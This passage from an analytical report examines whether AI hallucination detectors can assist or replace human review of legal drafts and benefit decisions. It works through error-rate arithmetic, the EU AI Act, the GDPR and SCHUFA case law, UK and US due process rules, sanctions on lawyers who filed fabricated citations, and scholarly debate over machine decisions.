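Having the reviewer read first prevents a clean report from influencing the initial reading. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance. But this order saves no reading time, and a referee who knows that software will check her work later might still read less carefully. Disagreements also take time to resolve. The breast screening paper describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who independently read each image. The radiologist and AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but 38% more cases needed arbitration.

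**Reviewing only flagged cases** saves the most time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some support for this approach from an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added a negligible benefit.

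Most of the remaining errors are then in decisions that no person reviews. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI decided 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences without human review. Even in the best combination, these contained about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors. If each sentence had been a benefit appeal, about 125 people would have received a wrong decision that no person had reviewed.

Seeing only flagged cases could also change how people judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when the software sends them a set of cases with more cancers than usual. The shift could help with the problem of rare errors but could also make a referee too quick to reject a sound draft.

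Despite its poor result in the table, reviewing only flagged cases could be the better choice for an overworked agency. The hypothetical agency with half the review time it needed missed 70% of its errors because its staff signed half of the drafts unread. Reading every flagged passage properly would improve on that. A ruling becomes an automated decision if the referee never opens it because nothing was flagged, but not if she reads it and skips only the unflagged citations.

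### What a random sample can measure

**Adding a random sample** to the flagged cases corrects few extra errors, but it is the only one of the four arrangements that can measure how many errors the detector misses. Suppose the hypothetical agency, with 300 material errors in its 10,000 drafts, adds a detector that flags 1,000 drafts containing 240 of the errors. Reviewing those drafts shows the agency that 24% of the flags were right. Without a random sample, though, it can't estimate how many errors remain in the other 9,000 drafts, which in this example is 60.

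If k is 80%, referees who read every draft would find only 12 of these 60 errors. The agency would then conclude that its detector misses about 5% of errors, when it actually misses 20%. Complaints and appeals would probably reveal fewer than 12.

Auditing a random sample avoids the problem only if the audit is much better than ordinary review. The auditor has to open every source and look for omissions, ideally without knowing whether the detector flagged the draft. Otherwise the audit will miss the same errors as ordinary review and make the detector look safer than it is.

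The sample also has to be large because the errors are rare. If the agency audits 500 of the 9,000 unflagged drafts and finds three errors, its best estimate is that the detector missed 54. But the true number could reasonably be from about 11 to 158, which puts the miss rate between 4% and 40%. Auditing 2,000 drafts and finding 13 errors would narrow the miss rate to between about 11% and 29%. At an hour per draft, that larger audit would take one person roughly a year.

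*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a related method for organisations in general. Experts evaluate AI outputs by the standards they apply to their own work, and the organisation uses the results to decide which answers to release without review while controlling the error rate among them. The paper also calculates the minimum human effort this requires, so an agency can't eliminate that effort with a better method. The agency would also have to keep sampling as the law and the mix of appeals change.

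## Does the law let a detector stand in for human oversight?

A detector can't stand in for human oversight under the European Union's AI Act, because the Act gives that role to "natural persons", meaning people. But the law doesn't always require a person to look at each decision. In courts, nearly all the rules and guidance leave the decision to a judge. Agencies have more freedom, and some countries let them issue certain benefit decisions without an official reading the file. A detector can make such decisions safer without legally replacing anyone. None of the main laws mentions hallucination detectors, so how the laws apply to them is often a matter of interpretation.

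### Which court tools does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 8(a) of that annex covers AI that helps a court research and interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to a particular case, whether the court or someone acting on its behalf uses the AI. The same point covers similar use in arbitration and other private dispute resolution.

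*Recital 61*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. It adds that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain human. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding on their own, and the Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't include automated judging. The barriers to a machine judge in Europe therefore come from national constitutions and the right to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal.

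Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
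- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A provider (the company or body that supplies the system) must register the system and document why it thinks the exemption applies.

*Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, doesn't include a citation checker. Its closest example is a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft doesn't address. The Service Desk would exempt this tool as an improvement to completed human work, as long as it doesn't suggest answers. A program that looks up the citations in a judge's own draft ought to qualify for the same reason.

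That reasoning fails if AI wrote the draft, because there is no completed human work to improve. The AI Act Service Desk also assesses combined systems as a whole. Software that only extracts facts from claims can be exempt, but the same function is high-risk inside a tool that also suggests text for the decision. A detector built into a drafting tool would probably be high-risk too, even if it would be exempt as a separate product. The drafting tool gets no exemption, even for small claims.

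How the Act treats a detector may also depend on the kind of error it looks for. Checking whether a case exists is much like a database search, which the Service Desk does not treat as high-risk. Checking whether a judgment supports a proposition requires interpreting the law, so it is harder to call a narrow procedural task. The Act could therefore regulate checks for misrepresented content more heavily than checks for invented cases. This difference may be justified, because checks for misrepresented content are also more likely to influence a judge.

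A detector that selects which drafts a judge reads closely has a weaker claim to exemption. The Service Desk does not treat software that assigns cases by workload or specialism as high-risk, but says that could change if the software assesses whether a case should go to one judge or a panel. It treats a tool that recommends whether a claim is admissible as high-risk even when court staff review the recommendation.

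All of this could change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Final guidelines should arrive by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The word "and" in point 8(a) is also open to argument. It joins research and interpretation with application, but the Service Desk considers it enough that a tool assists with one or the other.

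According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), lawyers' own tools fall outside point 8(a) because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. A program that checks briefs could therefore be high-risk when a court uses it but not when a law firm does.

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A European version of Nevada's drafting tool would almost certainly be high-risk, unless one of the same exemptions applied.

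### What the Act means by oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the court or agency using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

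These duties don't clearly require a person to check every decision. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for benefits or judgments. An agency could argue that lawmakers knew how to require individual checks and chose not to here, so a team that samples decisions and can halt the system is enough.

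The best reply is that Article 14 lets the overseer disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and that power is of little use if the overseer has never seen the ruling. The agency's argument seems stronger for routine calculations than for questions such as whether the hotel worker had good cause to quit.

The Act also requires only that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they miss. Gultekin-Várkonyi connects hallucinations to Article 13, on transparency, because they also obscure how the system reached its answer. A referee can't properly interpret a recommendation if the reasons given for it are fabricated.

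A detector has a clearer role under Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act sets no minimum and doesn't require separate figures for invented and misrepresented cases, so a single overall percentage might be enough. Adding a detector could help the provider meet Article 15. It could also help the referee oversee the system under Article 14, but it couldn't replace her in that role.

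These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It left Articles 6(3), 14, 15 and 26 and the text of Annex III unchanged.

The duties apply to a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have almost three years before the duties apply.

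The European Union has relaxed one duty that already applies. Providers and deployers must now take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### When does a score become the decision?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to public agencies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone unemployment benefits has such an effect. The main exception for a public agency applies when national or EU law authorises the automated decision and includes suitable safeguards.

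Germany has such a law for social benefits. Section 31a of the tenth book of its Social Code allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automated process would miss. Most other German administrative decisions can be fully automated only if a specific provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment.

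An agency could reasonably treat a clean detector report as evidence that no official needs to handle a case if the benefit depends only on age and contributions. The report would be much less convincing evidence in the hotel worker's case, because matching citations can't settle whether the change to her shifts justified leaving her job.

Agencies can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person sign an automated decision. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

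The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract. Without this rule, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain on the grounds that it had not made the final decision.

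It is uncertain how far the SCHUFA reasoning applies to detectors. SCHUFA's score predicted how a person would behave, whereas a hallucination detector assesses a text. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organisations. When one agency runs the drafting model and the detector and issues the ruling, a court may not need the SCHUFA reasoning and could just ask whether a person took part in the decision.

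Suppose the detector clears 920 of 1,000 drafts and a referee signs all 920, changing two. The 99.8% agreement could mean that she relied too heavily on the detector or that the other 918 drafts were right. Her working time would be better evidence. If she spent 20 seconds on each cleared draft and half an hour on each flagged one, it would be hard to argue that she had decided the cleared cases herself.

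A flag that sends a draft ruling to a referee leaves the decision with her, although the claimant may wait longer. If an agency instead scans claimants' own appeal letters and rejects any letter with a suspected fake citation, the flag ends the appeal, so the rejection is an automated decision. The SCHUFA reasoning could still apply if an official signs each rejection but nearly always follows the flag.

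### The British test

The British test depends more directly on whether a person took part. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

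The Act also relaxed the old rule, so an organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about each decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The rules remain much stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. If the hotel worker had left because night shifts made an illness worse, her medical evidence could bring her appeal under those stricter rules.

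British law allowed some benefit decisions to be automated long before this. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions for which the minister is responsible, as long as an officer is responsible for operating the computer.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, explained what human involvement requires in guidance written under the old Article 22. Reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, weigh it against all the available information and have the authority to reject it. The 2025 Act doesn't list such requirements, but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The older guidance is therefore a sensible guide to the new test but doesn't define it.

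Reviewing a random sample wouldn't meet that standard for the cases outside the sample. If a caseworker reads one cleared draft in twenty, she takes no part in the other 19 decisions, and the agency would need to give those 19 people the safeguards for automated decisions. British law lets the human review happen after the decision and only if someone asks for it, so the protection depends heavily on claimants realising that something is wrong.

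### Due process in American agencies

US federal law gives people no general right to a human decision. The main limit on agencies is due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before it takes away a person's liberty or property, which can include government benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments. The decision-maker had to be impartial, state the reasons for the decision and identify the evidence relied on.

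*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets the test for how much procedure other benefits require. Courts weigh three factors: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong result and how much another safeguard would help; and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

The hypothetical agency shows how a detector could help the government's case. If referees read the 9,000 drafts that the detector had not flagged, at half an hour each, they would spend 4,500 hours and find only 12 of the 60 remaining errors. But if they judged more independently and found 36, the safeguard would be worth three times as much. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, but an agency that has never measured how many errors its detector misses can offer little evidence about the risk of error.

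For unemployment claims, federal law more specifically requires states to offer anyone whose claim they deny a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. A state may have more room to automate the first decision than the appeal, because the hearing is the safeguard the law requires. No ruling seems to have settled whether software could serve as the tribunal, but that would be a difficult argument to make.

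In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence. Assistants may still sift and analyse it, so a referee could probably use AI summaries. The principle is hard to enforce, however, because when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court ruled that the lower court should not have questioned the official about how he reached his decision. A claimant who suspects that a referee signed an AI draft unread may therefore struggle to prove it.

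From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without any human review. The state later checked about 22,000 of the automated findings and found roughly 93% of them wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let a due process claim against agency officials proceed. Poor notice and little chance to respond were central to that claim, so the case doesn't establish that automation is unlawful when the procedure is otherwise fair.

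### Official guidance for judges

The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges and staff against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they independently verify AI output and encourages courts to set their own policies. The guidance is advisory, so a litigant probably couldn't overturn a ruling just because a judge ignored it.

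In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. Lee, the barrister who tracks fake citations, notes that the October 2025 version defines hallucinations and warns of invented cases, legislation and quotations. The guidance also covers misleading statements about how the law applies, which a lookup wouldn't catch.

Lee also quotes a tax tribunal judge who disclosed using AI to produce a decision. The judge considered the case suitable because it was a discrete procedural matter, decided on written submissions, and he did not have to assess any witness's honesty. His decision is a useful example of lawful assistance, but the hotel worker's appeal would fail most of those conditions because her referee hears testimony and may have to choose between her account and her employer's.

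International guidance takes a similar position. The Council of Europe's justice commission, CEPEJ, adopted an ethical charter in 2018 under which judges must be able to review the data behind an AI result and remain free to reject the result. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals also treat AI as support for judges rather than a replacement. Neither document binds a court unless national law adopts it.

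Lee quotes Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales, as being sure that many property disputes "could be amenable to machine-made decision-making". Vos left open whether society would want a machine to decide if people can stay in their homes. He was speaking about possible policy, and his speech doesn't change who may give judgment today.

### Does running a citation checker count as verification?

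So far, courts have not excused lawyers whose software missed a fake case. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (2024), a Texas lawyer used Claude to write part of a filing and then tried to check it with an AI feature from Lexis, which did not flag the problems. The federal judge fined him $2,000 and ordered him to take a course on generative AI.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and other AI tools to look for errors. He filed the brief without reading the finished version, and 21 of its 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and wrote that nobody should file a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

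Both lawyers in these rulings had used tools that failed, and neither had opened the cases. A lawyer who runs a reliable database lookup and then reads every judgment is clearly in a better position. The rulings don't settle whether a lawyer may read only the judgments that the lookup flags. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion of July 2024 leaves some room for that, because the amount of checking it expects depends on the tool and the task.

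In the English *Ayinde* case, the High Court told lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. A chatbot's assurance that a case exists wouldn't meet that instruction. Software that shows a lawyer the actual judgment might help her meet it, but she would still have to check the judgment herself.

California has written a version of the *Noland* rule into statute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) attributes the bill to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on AI errors. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the final text. The bill has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

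By law, court papers may not contain any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified". Lawyers who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify its output and must disclose its use to the court for all documents they submit. The citation rule covers citations from any source, but it addresses attorneys, so it is unclear what it requires of people who represent themselves.

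Summaries of the bill can be misleading because legislators changed it several times. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) traces the versions. An earlier version used the *Noland* court's phrase "personally read and verified", but the final text drops "read and". Legislators also removed two provisions, one requiring judges to disclose when they or their staff had relied on generative AI for a ruling and another making arbitrators responsible for every part of an award. GovBuddy's summary still includes the arbitrator clause.

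Lawyers can argue that a good citation checker is enough because legislators deleted "read and", words they could have kept if they had wanted attorneys to read every case. Others can respond that "personally" would mean very little if a lawyer could leave the whole task to software. The second argument seems stronger for checking whether a case's content is misrepresented, because a lawyer can hardly verify what a judgment held without looking at it. For checking only that a case exists, a lookup that the lawyer runs herself may well be enough.

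The rule for arbitrators is stricter. They may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, and they may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. There will likely be disputes in California over whether letting the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator draft an award is delegation or just assistance. The definition of generative AI covers systems that can generate text and similar content, so it would include a detector that uses an agent built on GPT-5, but probably not one that uses a simple database lookup.

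On judges' use of generative AI, SB 574 only directs the Judicial Council, which sets rules for California's courts, to revisit its existing standard. The law doesn't impose the same ban on judges, and it doesn't regulate benefit agencies.

### Three arrangements

The table applies these rules to the three ways a court or agency might use a detector. "Settled" means a statute, binding judgment or consistent body of official guidance gives a fairly clear answer.

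| Arrangement | What is fairly settled | What is open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A detector assists a judge, who reads the draft and decides | The judge may use it and remains responsible for the ruling | Whether the AI Act's exemptions cover the detector, especially if AI wrote the draft |
| A detector selects which cases a caseworker sees, and the agency releases the rest | In the EU and UK, releasing a case nobody considered is an automated decision | How much attention a caseworker must give the selected cases before her involvement is meaningful |
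| A detector releases every decision it clears, and no caseworker reviews any | EU agencies need a legal basis and safeguards; UK agencies must provide safeguards | Whether sampling meets Article 14 of the AI Act, and how much automation American due process allows |

An agency that uses the second arrangement would mislead a claimant by saying "Our staff review decisions" if the detector had cleared the claimant's case and nobody had opened it. In the EU and the UK, the agency has to classify each decision by what happened in that person's case.

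A court that tried the third arrangement would face a more basic problem, because a law that lets an agency automate benefit decisions doesn't give software the power to act as a judge, however good the detector is. A legislature would have to authorise automated judgments, and the courts would then have to decide whether the constitution allows them.

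## Should detectors replace human review, assist it, or neither?

People disagree about what an agency should do even where the law lets it choose. Some want detectors only to assist a human reviewer, while others would let detectors replace the reviewer wherever they check better. Another group would give people and software separate tasks. The most cautious would keep generative AI out of legal decisions, which would leave detectors much less to do. Most of these people were writing about machine decisions or AI drafting in general, so applying their arguments to detectors takes some interpretation.

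### Detectors may only assist

Thomson Reuters' *How courts are responding to AI reliability concerns*, an article based on a webinar, reports that judges want AI to support human judgment without replacing it. They use it to polish drafts, spot issues and schedule hearings. Thomson Reuters sells such tools to courts, so it has a commercial reason to present AI as a helpful assistant. But according to law professor Cary Coglianese's *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the Chief Justice of the United States also predicted a continuing role for human judges in his 2023 year-end report.

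The best arguments for this position concern accountability and the duty to give reasons more than accuracy. Someone has to answer for a decision. If a referee wrongly refuses the hotel worker's claim, a higher board can reverse her and the agency can discipline her, but nobody can hold a detector responsible in that way. The referee also has to give reasons, and if she can't justify a refusal in legal terms, she has to change the outcome. That requirement doesn't constrain a program that writes plausible reasons for any outcome.

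A referee can also hear the parties. The worker might mention that her new shifts ended after the last bus home, a fact that no form had a field for. Someone then has to judge whether that fact matters, and whether a precedent that neither side cited applies to it.

Worledge and colleagues designed their Los Angeles tool to leave the decision to court staff. Accuracy alone is a weak reason for that choice, since the tool did nearly as well by itself as the students who used it. A better reason is that a default judgment is a court order, and someone at the court should be responsible for it. That person doesn't have to be a judge or an attorney, and the court is considering giving these reviews to clerks.

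The main objection is that people can be held responsible for decisions they haven't properly checked. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without having meaningful control over it. A referee who signs forty AI drafts a day could easily end up in that position. This risk is also part of Green's case against oversight rules. Supporters can reply that the agency should give her enough time and share responsibility for the errors she misses. That reply holds only if the agency does both, and the added review would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

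### Detectors should replace people where they check better

This position starts from the weaknesses of human review: reviewers miss errors, and caseloads grow. Some of the work is also mechanical. Checking whether a cited case exists, for example, takes no legal judgment, and software handles the hundredth citation the same way as the first.

One paper, *Closing the Loop* (2026), argues openly for machine verification, in which the language model "proposes" and a verifier "disposes". The idea comes from AI mathematics, where a model suggests a proof and a separate program checks it. In the legal version, the argument would be written in a formal language, and software would check whether the conclusion follows. No argument that failed this check would reach the final output. The model could guess freely because the verifier would follow fixed rules.

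The paper doesn't claim that current systems can do this. It calls them useful aids that can't reason about law on their own, and says law needs provable guarantees as well as high accuracy.

The harder problem is translation, because someone would have to turn "good cause" into code and the hotel worker's testimony into a list of facts. If the code didn't count a move to night shifts as a substantial change, the verifier would approve a refusal that followed logically from the wrong rule. Unlike most statements that mathematicians try to prove, the claim that a change of shifts is "substantial" often can't be proved or disproved.

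Other researchers design systems that let detectors replace human review, without arguing that they should. In the system Noël and colleagues describe, answers that score above a threshold pass through, and low scores trigger a new search or human review. They don't say that lawyers should stop reading the answers that pass. But if an agency used the system as described, nobody would have to read the one-sentence summary of the worker's hearing, which got a perfect score even though it left out her complaint.

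*Falkor-IRAC* (2026) also separates writing from checking. A "verifier agent" checks whether a valid path of citations in a legal database supports the model's answer. The system is designed for India, which has about 50 million pending court cases. In designs like these, an engineer who sets a threshold may in effect decide which cases a person sees.

*AI for Judges Is Both Inevitable and a Good Thing, Done Correctly* (2025), an opinion column in the National Law Review, takes a middle position in response to the faulty rulings that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew. American courts receive 66 million filings a year, and the column argues that banning AI ignores this workload while verification rules add to it. It calls for better tools to take over the checking so that judges can concentrate on testimony and judgment. The column claims that tools with no hallucinated cases or misstatements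 of law already exist, but it gives no test results, and the detector tests make the claim about misstatements hard to believe.

Naito objects to using AI to verify AI. A probabilistic checker needs checking too, so a person who approves a draft only because the checker passed it is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. This is a strong objection to detectors that judge whether a case supports a claim. It is much weaker against a database lookup, and Naito's argument excludes outputs that software can verify mechanically.

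Supporters of replacement can add that nobody has verified the accuracy of most human reviewers either. A detector whose miss rate has been measured in careful audits might be safer to rely on than a reviewer whose miss rate is unknown.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq (2020) gives the most developed defence of machine decisions in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that people should not have a right to have a human decide their case, and tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Beyond accurate confidence scores, this right would require a system that does not rely on flawed training data, meets common industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. He admits that the details need more work.

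His main argument is about the total number of errors, because a human reviewer fixes some of a machine's mistakes but adds new ones. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the total only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

In the hypothetical agency, 300 of 10,000 drafts contain an error, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them fixes 180. If she also introduces errors into more than about 1.9% of the 9,700 sound drafts, more drafts will contain errors after her review than before it.

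Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He also notes that differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places, after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. He accepts that disparities alone don't prove the system got worse.

Huq then considers a case that seems to refute him. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was found only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people with weak claims, and that wealth may be a better predictor than merit of who appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's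 deserved low grades raised. He would rather fix the tool, which would also help people in Taylor's position who never complain.

Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. An overworked official who quickly ranks a welfare claimant may humiliate her more than a machine would. Coglianese agrees and expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. Some legal scholars would go further and sometimes require automation when it outperforms people and the stakes are high.

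Huq limits his argument to high-volume decisions with enough past data to make good predictions, and he includes welfare decisions among them. He excludes decisions with an ethical or normative element, which he says rules out many of the functions of courts. Deciding whether someone had "good cause" to quit a job arguably has such an element.

Huq's evidence also predates ChatGPT and concerns predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend. A probation officer can easily make a good prediction worse, but a referee who looks up a citation and finds no such case is unlikely to spoil a sound draft. Because w is close to zero for citation checks, Huq's argument gives little reason to remove the referee from them.

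Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the general argument that machines should help or replace people because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq concedes part of this by excluding normative decisions, so the remaining dispute is largely about how many official decisions are normative.

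### Give each task to a person or to a machine

Some legal scholars think the worst option is to have a judge and an AI system work on the same task. A person who monitors a system that is usually right gradually stops noticing when it is wrong, and loses the skill to do the work herself. She also tends to assume that the system reasons as she does, which makes its stranger mistakes harder to see. In practice the software then makes the decision, but it looks like the judge's own because she signs it.

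This can be worse than delegating the task openly. A court that handed a decision to software would need a legal basis and good evidence that the software was safe, but it may accept an "assistant" with much less evidence because everyone expects the judge to catch the mistakes.

These scholars would instead divide the judge's work into smaller tasks. Once someone has tested the software, it could transcribe hearings, sort files and remove names from published judgments. The judge would find the facts and apply the law. Where the software's work can't be separated from the judge's, as when the judge edits an AI draft, the court would have to give the whole task to one of them, even if that means banning AI from it.

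For citations, software would confirm that each case exists and that each quotation matches the source. Only a human reviewer would judge whether the case supports the claim, by reading it without repeating the software's checks.

The Los Angeles experiment is some evidence against this position. Students and the tool worked on the same requirements, and the students did better with it than without it. Supporters can reasonably answer that attention and skill fade over months, not in a four-hour session, but much of the evidence for this comes from flying, driving and medical diagnosis. A mixed process can do worse than a person alone, but it is unknown whether it usually does in legal work.

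It is also hard to decide which tasks are minor. If software summarising a hearing leaves out a text message about a worker's shifts, it influences the part of the decision that was supposed to stay human, even though summarising seems like office work.

### Keep generative AI out of legal decisions

Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that hallucination and overreliance make each other worse. If a decision rests on an invented source, nobody can properly explain or contest it. Overreliance makes people less likely to notice the invention, because they trust text that sounds confident. Explanations might help if they took a form that lawyers could challenge, but she doubts that either problem will ever be fully solved. Until they are, she advises against using AI tools in legal work at all.

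One of her examples is a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a chatbot's rent calculation to undisputed documents. This example is weak evidence because her source is a LinkedIn post. She also cites a study of 122 American managers who followed an algorithm's biased hiring recommendations. The researchers attributed the managers' willingness to do so to a reduced sense of guilt.

She adds that checking AI output can take more effort than doing the work by hand. AI saves time only if

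time to generate the draft + time to check it < time to do the work unaided

If checking a draft's 20 citations takes the 100 minutes estimated earlier, the draft saves no time on any ruling that a referee could research and write herself in 90 minutes. A referee who writes her own ruling has normally read the cases she cites, so she doesn't need a separate check. A good detector would shorten the checking, so this argument for restraint weakens as detectors improve.

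At least one court system restricts generative AI by task. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy, the first by an Indian court, bars district courts from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning but allows administrative and translation uses if someone verifies the output.

Restraint in using AI harms people waiting in a queue. Human reviewers couldn't meet the demand for a complete solution either, since staff in Los Angeles approved defective requests without any AI. Supporters of restraint can reply that a tired attorney who overlooks a date doesn't invent a precedent. But a ban on AI in chambers wouldn't keep invented precedents out of court, because the parties can still file them. Judge Debra McLaughlin, a speaker at the Thomson Reuters webinar, described polished but wrong filings from people without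 lawyers, which lead to extra checking and hearings.

Naito would limit the volume of submissions instead. His proposal scores each one by countable features, such as its length and number of citations, and makes those above a cap wait. Nobody has to judge the content, so the scheme needs neither a detector nor more reviewers. In simulations with assumed numbers, it delayed the point at which work exceeds review capacity by a median of three years, compared with strengthening review alone. Most of the simulations lost that advantage if the effect faded within about six years. The proposal is better suited to courts that receive filings from anyone than to an agency producing its own drafts. Naito acknowledges drawbacks such as slower access.

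### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether human review exists mainly to reduce errors. If it does, a good enough detector could in principle persuade those who want detectors only to assist reviewers that they can replace them. But if review exists so that someone has to consider the hotel worker's reasons and answer to her, even a detector with perfect recall could not replace it.

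People also disagree about whether checking a citation can be separated from judging its meaning. Checking that a case exists can be, because its existence doesn't depend on the argument that cites it, but checking whether the case is misrepresented requires judging what it means. Quotations fall in between, since a quotation can match the source word for word and still mislead by omitting the exception that follows. The separation also fails if a referee sees the word "verified" and thinks the software checked more than it did.

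A fair test would compare actual staff and an available tool on the same files, because either side of the debate can get the result it wants by choosing what to compare. Critics of automation often have in mind a careful judge who reads every source, while supporters may compare an attorney who has four minutes per file with software that doesn't exist yet.

The last disagreement is about who should bear the losses from uncaught errors. Restrepo and colleagues argue that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch, which changes the analysis of professional responsibility and liability. Lawyers in early cases said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but an agency could hardly say that now. Yet the claimant bears most of the loss, while the agency saves the cost of review. Making agencies pay for uncaught errors would give them a reason to measure their detectors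 properly, whichever position they took on human review.

### Three test cases

The table shows how each position would probably apply to three tasks.

| Position | Citation check | Default judgment | Contested benefit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist only | Software flags, a person decides | Staff decide using the tool's evidence | A referee hears the case and decides, with a detector as an aid |
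| Replace where better | Software alone confirms that cases exist | The tool decides routine files if it beats staff in audits | Software settles fixed factual rules, and perhaps more |
| Divide the tasks | Software checks existence and quotations, a person checks meaning | Software compares dates and sums, staff judge the rest | Software transcribes the hearing, the referee writes the ruling |
| Restrain generative AI | A plain database lookup is fine | Ordinary software may compare sums | No AI draft |

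The four positions agree most on checking citations. All are compatible with using a database lookup to find invented cases, though under the assist-only position a person would still be responsible for the result. They disagree again on using software to assess whether a case supports a claim.

**The default judgment** is harder, and the Los Angeles results partly support Huq. On the five requirements with defects, each group of students made 1,020 checks, 89 of which involved a defect. The unaided students missed 22 defects and wrongly rejected about 128 sound items, for about 150 errors. Those with the tool missed 14 and wrongly rejected about 70, for about 84 errors. Approving everything would have produced 89 errors, so if every error counts equally, unaided review was worse than no review.

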